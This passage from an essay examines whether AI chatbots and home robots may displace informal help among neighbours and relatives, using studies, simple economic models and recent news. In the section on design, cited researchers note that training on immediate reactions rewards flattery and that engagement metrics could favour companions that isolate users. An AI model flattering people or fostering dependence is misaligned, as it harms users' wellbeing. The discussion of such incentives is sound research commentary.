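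Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that when someone turns to an AI companion, the friends and relatives she would have talked to also lose her company and support. They suggest that these effects could build up across a community and weaken the social life that Putnam described in *Bowling Alone*. However, they surveyed only the users, so they had no evidence about the friends and relatives.

### AI that helps people support each other

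A chatbot can also make someone a better friend. A woman whose neighbour has just had a miscarriage may stay away because she is afraid of saying the wrong thing. If a chatbot suggests a few words and tells her that a short visit is usually welcome, and she visits, the neighbour gets company she would otherwise have missed, which would be an example of AI crowding in human help.

Denton and colleagues report that practising a difficult conversation with AI can make people more confident when they have it with a person. They see the most promise for people who are anxious or would face stigma for seeking professional help. The same practice could leave others with less experience of real disagreement, since a chatbot rarely acts hurt or leaves in anger.

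Some teenagers seem to use AI companions to practise for human relationships, and others seem to use them in place of people. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from people aged 13 to 17 and found descriptions of both uses. The posts can't show which is more common, because the researchers searched particularly for signs of attachment, distress and overuse, and a teenager who practised asking someone out and then did it had little reason to post about it.

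AI help with wording has a drawback if the recipient values the effort more than the words. The neighbour might be touched by a message of sympathy, but if she learned that a chatbot had written it, she might wonder how much her friend had thought about her.

AI could instead connect people and let them talk to each other. Zhang and colleagues propose companions that join in with a user's family or friends and encourage shared activities, but did not test any. The Canadian trial offers some support for a simpler version. Its most effective treatment was pairing two new students and asking them to text each other every day, which a university could arrange without AI.

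## How far do the older findings carry over to AI?

Pensions, paid carers and small loans each met one or two needs, usually under rules about who could have them. A chatbot will answer almost anyone about almost anything, even late at night. The older studies therefore probably understate how much AI could displace help that consists of talk, and overstate how much it could displace help that requires money or physical work.

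### Price, rules, privacy and people

A free chatbot should displace more help in total than an expensive service would. Old people in France used more paid care where it was cheaper, and asking a chatbot another question usually costs nothing. But people ask a free service many things they would never have asked anyone, as the parents on the imaginary estate did, so the average answer displaces less help.

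Many older services also turned people away. Friendly societies voted on new members, and Ghanaians who could not afford the premiums went without health insurance. Most chatbots require little more than an account. This open access could displace more help because more people can use a chatbot instead of asking a neighbour, though some of them had nobody to ask. It also avoids the damage that Kumlin and Rothstein blamed on means tests, because no official has to decide whether a parent is poor enough to get advice about a fever.

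AI probably displaces more of the help people give each other when its use is private, since people like the Kenyans who paid to hide their earnings may prefer to keep their troubles from the neighbours. Privacy can also hide that someone needs help. If a carer's car is outside a house every morning, neighbours can guess that somebody inside is unwell, but they can't see a conversation with a chatbot about chest pains. In the office scenarios that Chow and colleagues tested, workers were much less willing to involve a colleague when the AI was private than when it was in a shared workspace.

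The lack of a human helper matters less for how many visits people lose than for how much each lost visit harms them. If a paid carer takes over the cleaning that an old man's daughter used to do on Tuesdays, he still sees somebody that day, whereas a chatbot brings no visitor. Einhorn Collaborative's *Insisting on What AI Still Can't Replace* includes a related argument from Jonathan Gruber, who led part of the work of a foundation that funds projects on social connection (and is not the economist who studied church charity). He argues that relationships deepen when each person depends on the other, and that with AI "the contribution and the value flow in just one direction". With a paid carer, the old man can at least give some attention in return, for example by asking about her children.

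### Losing several reasons to call

The range of needs that AI meets may be the most important difference. Suppose two neighbours have five separate reasons to get in touch: questions about children, help with forms, finding a good plumber, talking over a bad day, and childminding. If each has a 30 percent chance of coming up in any month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one comes up is 83 percent. That chance falls only to 76 percent if a service removes one reason, but to 30 percent if it removes four.

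The losses also get larger when fewer reasons remain. Removing one of five reasons causes a loss of 7 percentage points, while removing one of the last two causes a loss of 21. Most of the older studies measured what happened when a service removed one reason and left the others, so the small effects they found may be a poor guide to the effects of AI. The calculation exaggerates the danger for close friends, who call each other without needing a reason. It is more realistic for neighbours who like each other but need an excuse to get in touch.

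People in some places also have more help to lose than others. In an essay in *Heart & Soul*, a collection of experts' views from Imagining the Digital Future, the University of Oregon sociologist Aneesh Aneesh expects people to take up AI faster where family support has already weakened. If he is right, the early effects could look small because AI is spreading first among people who were helping each other least. The villages of Karnataka, where neighbours lend each other rice and kerosene, would then be a better guide to what AI might do later in poorer countries than to what it is doing now in an American suburb.

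### Robots in the home

AI can still do very little physical work in people's homes, so the parent with the feverish baby needs somebody to mind the older child. In the summer of 2026, Tau Robotics began renting a humanoid robot to some San Francisco households for $30 an hour to vacuum, clean counters and take out the rubbish, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. Technicians in virtual reality goggles supervise the robot through its cameras and mostly direct where it vacuums. It can't walk upstairs. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that such robots can fall over and thrash about, and that "you wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby".

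Other companies promise more. The start-up Gatsby charges $150 a visit, about the price of a human cleaning service in San Francisco, and says its robots work without a live operator, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. The co-president of the Chinese carmaker Xpeng expects its robot to reach homes in one to two years, Poultney (2026) reports in *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*.

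However, a robot can reach homes before it can do much there. Fortune (2025) reported that when a reporter tried the $20,000 NEO robot in 2025, it did none of its tasks autonomously. Its maker, 1X, later planned to deliver it by December 2026 but had not specified which chores it would do without human help, according to OODA Loop. The experts cited by CBS News expect robots that do housework well and reliably to be at least five or ten years away. Progress in AI software could bring them sooner.

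If robots become reliable, they will resemble paid home care without a carer in the home. Relatives would probably do less cleaning and washing, and people who can still cook, though slowly and with some pain, might stop, as economists suspect happened in Israel. A robot's remote operator might notice that an old woman had not eaten, but many people would dislike having a stranger look around their kitchen.

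### A projection by kind of need

| Need | Closest precedent | Likely change in informal help | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and information | Stack Overflow | Many fewer simple questions; a smaller fall in those that depend on knowing the person | High for strangers online, moderate for neighbours and colleagues |
| Emotional support | Two weeks without AI | Small fall on average, perhaps larger for heavy users | Low |
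| Money and insurance | Pensions and health insurance | Little direct change | Moderate |
| Hands-on care | Paid home care | Little change until robots are reliable, then fewer chores done by relatives | Moderate for now, low for later |
| Emergencies | Disasters | People still help, but may know fewer of those nearby | Low |

We can be least confident about emotional support because none of the older services is a good precedent. Paid carers come closest, but the French estimate of their effect on moral support was too imprecise to be useful. The two-week deactivation experiment also provides little evidence, because few participants had used AI for company.

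A chatbot can't give or lend anyone money, so its effect on gifts and loans should be mostly indirect. For instance, it might help an old man claim a benefit he didn't know about, and his relatives might respond by sending him less, as relatives did in most of the developing countries where economists tested for this response.

It is hard to judge how AI would affect help in emergencies, because people readily help strangers after a disaster, whatever they did before it. But they may not know who lives alone or who has a spare key. Denton and colleagues add that people have historically responded to public crises with shared grief and outrage, which draw communities together. They also make a plausible guess that people who cope with such events by talking to AI may take less part in that shared response.

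### What happens as AI improves

None of the older services improved as quickly as AI. In the model of two neighbours who trade favours, each keeps helping while

6 ≤ 4.5(4 − s),

where s is what the service is worth to someone in need. Help stops once s passes about 2.67. Suppose a chatbot is worth nothing for a certain kind of favour at first, and its value rises by 0.5 a year. After five years s is 2.5, and the neighbours help each other exactly as before. In the sixth year it reaches 3 and they stop. A researcher who compared the first year with the fifth would find no crowding out and might wrongly expect none in future.

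The neighbours are worse off on the task itself only while s is between 2.67 and 4, so a chatbot that improves faster leaves them worse off for less time.

People may also look ahead. Suppose s is only 1 today, but in each period there is a chance h that a much better chatbot will appear and put an end to the favours. A favour one period away now counts for 0.9(1 − h) instead of 0.9, because the arrangement may not last that long. The condition becomes

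6 ≤ [0.9(1 − h) / (1 − 0.9(1 − h))] · ½(4 − s).

The neighbours keep helping only if h is below about 11 percent at s = 1, or about 5 percent at s = 2. They can therefore stop doing each other favours because they expect better AI, even before it exists.

Few people would calculate like this about feeding a neighbour's cat, and those who are fond of their neighbours wouldn't stop helping them because they expected to need them less. More plausibly, newcomers to a street would make less effort to get to know people they don't expect to need.

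### People who do not use AI

Banerjee and colleagues built a tea-shop model to explain their results in India. In the model, people maintain ties by going to the same place, and going is worth less when others stay away. The same reasoning could apply to a class discussion group or an office kitchen.

Suppose half of a neighbourhood uses AI. Before AI, everyone turns up 80 percent of the time, which solves

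e = 0.4 + 0.25 · e_U + 0.25 · e_N,

where e_U and e_N are how often AI users and non-users turn up. Then AI gives users some of the advice they used to get from other people, so ties become worth a fifth less to them and their two weights fall from 0.25 to 0.20. Nothing changes directly for non-users. In the last row of the table, users also become less helpful to non-users, and the weight non-users put on them falls to 0.15.

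| Situation | Users turn up | Non-users turn up | Chance that two non-users meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Ties worth less to users | 69% | 76% | 58% |
| Users also less helpful to non-users | 67% | 67% | 44% |

In the last case, non-users see each other almost a third less often, as large a loss as users suffer, and they have no chatbot to make up for it. The student who never used AI was in a similar position when she asked her friends for a hint and they sent her ChatGPT's code.

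The weights are invented, so the table shows only that such losses are possible. The losses should be smaller among relatives and old friends, who arrange to meet, and in places where people have to go whether or not they expect advice, such as the school where they pick up their children.

### Could AI bring people together?

The best argument against the worry that AI will crowd out help is that it could affect friends the way services seem to have affected families in northern Europe, where help to parents was more common but less demanding. If AI takes over the dull requests and leaves people with more time and money, they may spend both on company they have chosen, so that friends run fewer errands for each other and have lunch together more often.

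The deactivation experiment offers little support for this, but two weeks is too short to settle the question. If AI makes workers more productive, the benefit might come years later as higher pay or a shorter working week, and only if employers pass it on.

AI might also introduce people who could help each other. Business Insider's *The Price We'll Pay for Our AI Future* (2023), an essay otherwise gloomy about AI and loneliness, proposes a chatbot that acts as a mutual friend. It would find people with similar interests or needs, introduce them and encourage them to meet. The essay reports that nearly half of young adults in a 2021 survey had made a close friend through their existing friends. Someone with few friends therefore gets few introductions, and a chatbot could supply some. Gruber cites a survey in which nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted to connect with people different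 from themselves, and the obstacle they named most often was a lack of opportunity.

Matching could help with practical needs too. The woman next door may be happy to feed the parent's cat but not know that the parent is going away. Neither essay cites a trial, though, and there seem to be no published results from an AI system that matches neighbours who need help with neighbours willing to give it.

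Simpler software has led more people to help in emergencies. In *Mobile-Phone Dispatch of Laypersons for CPR in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Ringh, Rosenqvist and colleagues (2015) tested a system in Stockholm that used phone locations to send trained volunteers to people nearby whose hearts had stopped. Bystanders began resuscitation in 62 percent of cases when the system alerted volunteers and 48 percent when it did not, although the trial found no clear improvement in survival. The volunteers were already willing to help but had not known that anyone needed them. They were strangers to the people they helped, and the trial did not examine whether any friendships formed.

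An app that matches people well could weaken particular ties while increasing the total amount of help. In Kranton's model, people treat their partners worse when they can easily find others. If an app needs only ten minutes to find someone to feed the cat, a parent has less reason to stay on good terms with the woman next door. A designer could reduce this problem by matching the same few households repeatedly, much as microfinance lenders brought borrowers closer by making the same women meet regularly.

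### When the service disappears

A neighbour may move away, but a company or a government can withdraw an AI service from millions of people at once. Character.AI, the companion service whose users Zhang and colleagues surveyed, began bankruptcy proceedings on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the platform was still running but would be wound down if it found no suitable buyer. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) adds that a court approved the bidding rules on November 4. In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would continue. However, the company will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18.

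The users nearly lost something that other companies could not fully replace. A person who has talked to the same invented character every night for a year can find another chatbot in minutes, but the new one won't have any record of those conversations.

Four months earlier, the U.S. government had caused a withdrawal for different reasons. On June 12, Anthropic disabled two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the government ordered it to stop anyone who was not a U.S. national from using them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not check the nationality of so many users. It also summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that no coherent legal framework governs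 when the government may give such an order. The models returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article.

Few people probably went without everyday help during the nineteen days when these models were unavailable. According to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cybersecurity abilities, and a parent could have asked another company's chatbot about a fever that same night. Competition between AI companies protects people from losing one service, but not from a long power cut, when everyone on a street loses every chatbot at once and may need help from neighbours they have stopped calling.

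Informal help might not come back at that point. In the model, removing the service makes it worthwhile for the two neighbours to help each other again, but only if each expects the other to do the same. If both expect a refusal, neither calls. Experience with older services is mixed. American churches gave more after the welfare cuts of 1996, but ties in Hyderabad had still not recovered two years after microfinance lending stopped. Someone who moved to the street after chatbots arrived has no earlier habit of exchanging help with these neighbours to return to.

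Practice might help. Greg Sherwin, another contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's collection, recommends "chaos engineering" and "dumb homes". In chaos engineering, a method from the software industry, engineers deliberately break part of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. Residents of a street could do something similar by adapting the safety drills that neighbours in Iwanuma ran before the tsunami, so that they practise checking on each other without using their phones.

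### What designers and governments could do

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, propose that developers train AI with evidence of how people fare over months and years, an approach they call long-horizon alignment. Developers now rely heavily on people's immediate reactions to answers, which reward flattery and effortless help regardless of how these affect the user over a year.

They also warn that the companies behind recommendation algorithms attempted something similar and mostly ended up measuring whether users kept coming back. For a companion chatbot, that measure could be worse than useless, because a user who has lost touch with friends may come back more often. Better evidence is expensive to collect, and researchers struggle to trace a change in someone's life to something the AI does. Even a perfect record of users' wellbeing would leave out the neighbour whom people no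 longer ask for help. To include that neighbour, developers or public bodies would have to survey people who don't use AI.

Designers could make smaller changes sooner. They could make a work team's AI conversations visible to the whole team by default, though some people might then ask neither the AI nor a colleague. They could also have a chatbot suggest calling someone nearby when a person needs to be there, such as when a parent has to drive one child to hospital and leave another behind.

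Freeland Fisher objects to leaving lonely people to solve the problem on their own, and puts more responsibility on governments and communities. She wants every young person to have a mentor, every caregiver to be paid, and every neighbourhood to have places to meet. In her contribution to *Heart & Soul*, she also calls for more face-to-face contact and for teaching people how to ask for help, which she thinks American ideas about self-help discourage.

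The evidence supports some of these ideas better than others. Places to meet are promising if ties depend on chance encounters, especially places that people visit anyway. Teaching people to ask for help also makes sense, since people give far more when asked. Paying family caregivers is harder to assess, because it makes informal help more like a formal service, and Titmuss might have expected it to weaken the motive to give. But a daughter paid to look after her father still sees him every day, and she may badly need the money.

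All such proposals face the objection that it is wrong to keep people needy for the sake of the community. Denton and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of it. They say long-horizon alignment raises questions of paternalism, because what people want now may conflict with what a developer thinks is good for them, and cultures disagree about what a good life is. Gruber similarly asks readers of Einhorn Collaborative's essay not to judge people who try AI companions, since they may simply be longing for a kinder world. The objection is surely right about the parent, because nobody should deny her good advice about a fever so that the woman next door can feel useful.

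None of these writers proposes that, and in some cases neighbours would not have to give anything up to stay in touch. When s = 3 in the model, both neighbours would rather keep trading favours and stop only because neither can rely on the other. A government could restore their arrangement by making the chatbot worse, so that s falls below 2.67, or by making favours about 5 percent less trouble (5.7 instead of 6). A shared key safe or a street message group might be enough to do the second, and everyone would keep the chatbot.

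Once s passes 4, the neighbours do better on the task without each other, and only the side benefits justify encouraging the favours. Some of those benefits go to other people, such as residents who would like to live on a friendlier street. Those residents can organise a street party or take turns checking on the woman who lives alone. It would be unfair to make the parent give up a chatbot that helps her look after her baby so that they can have a friendlier street.
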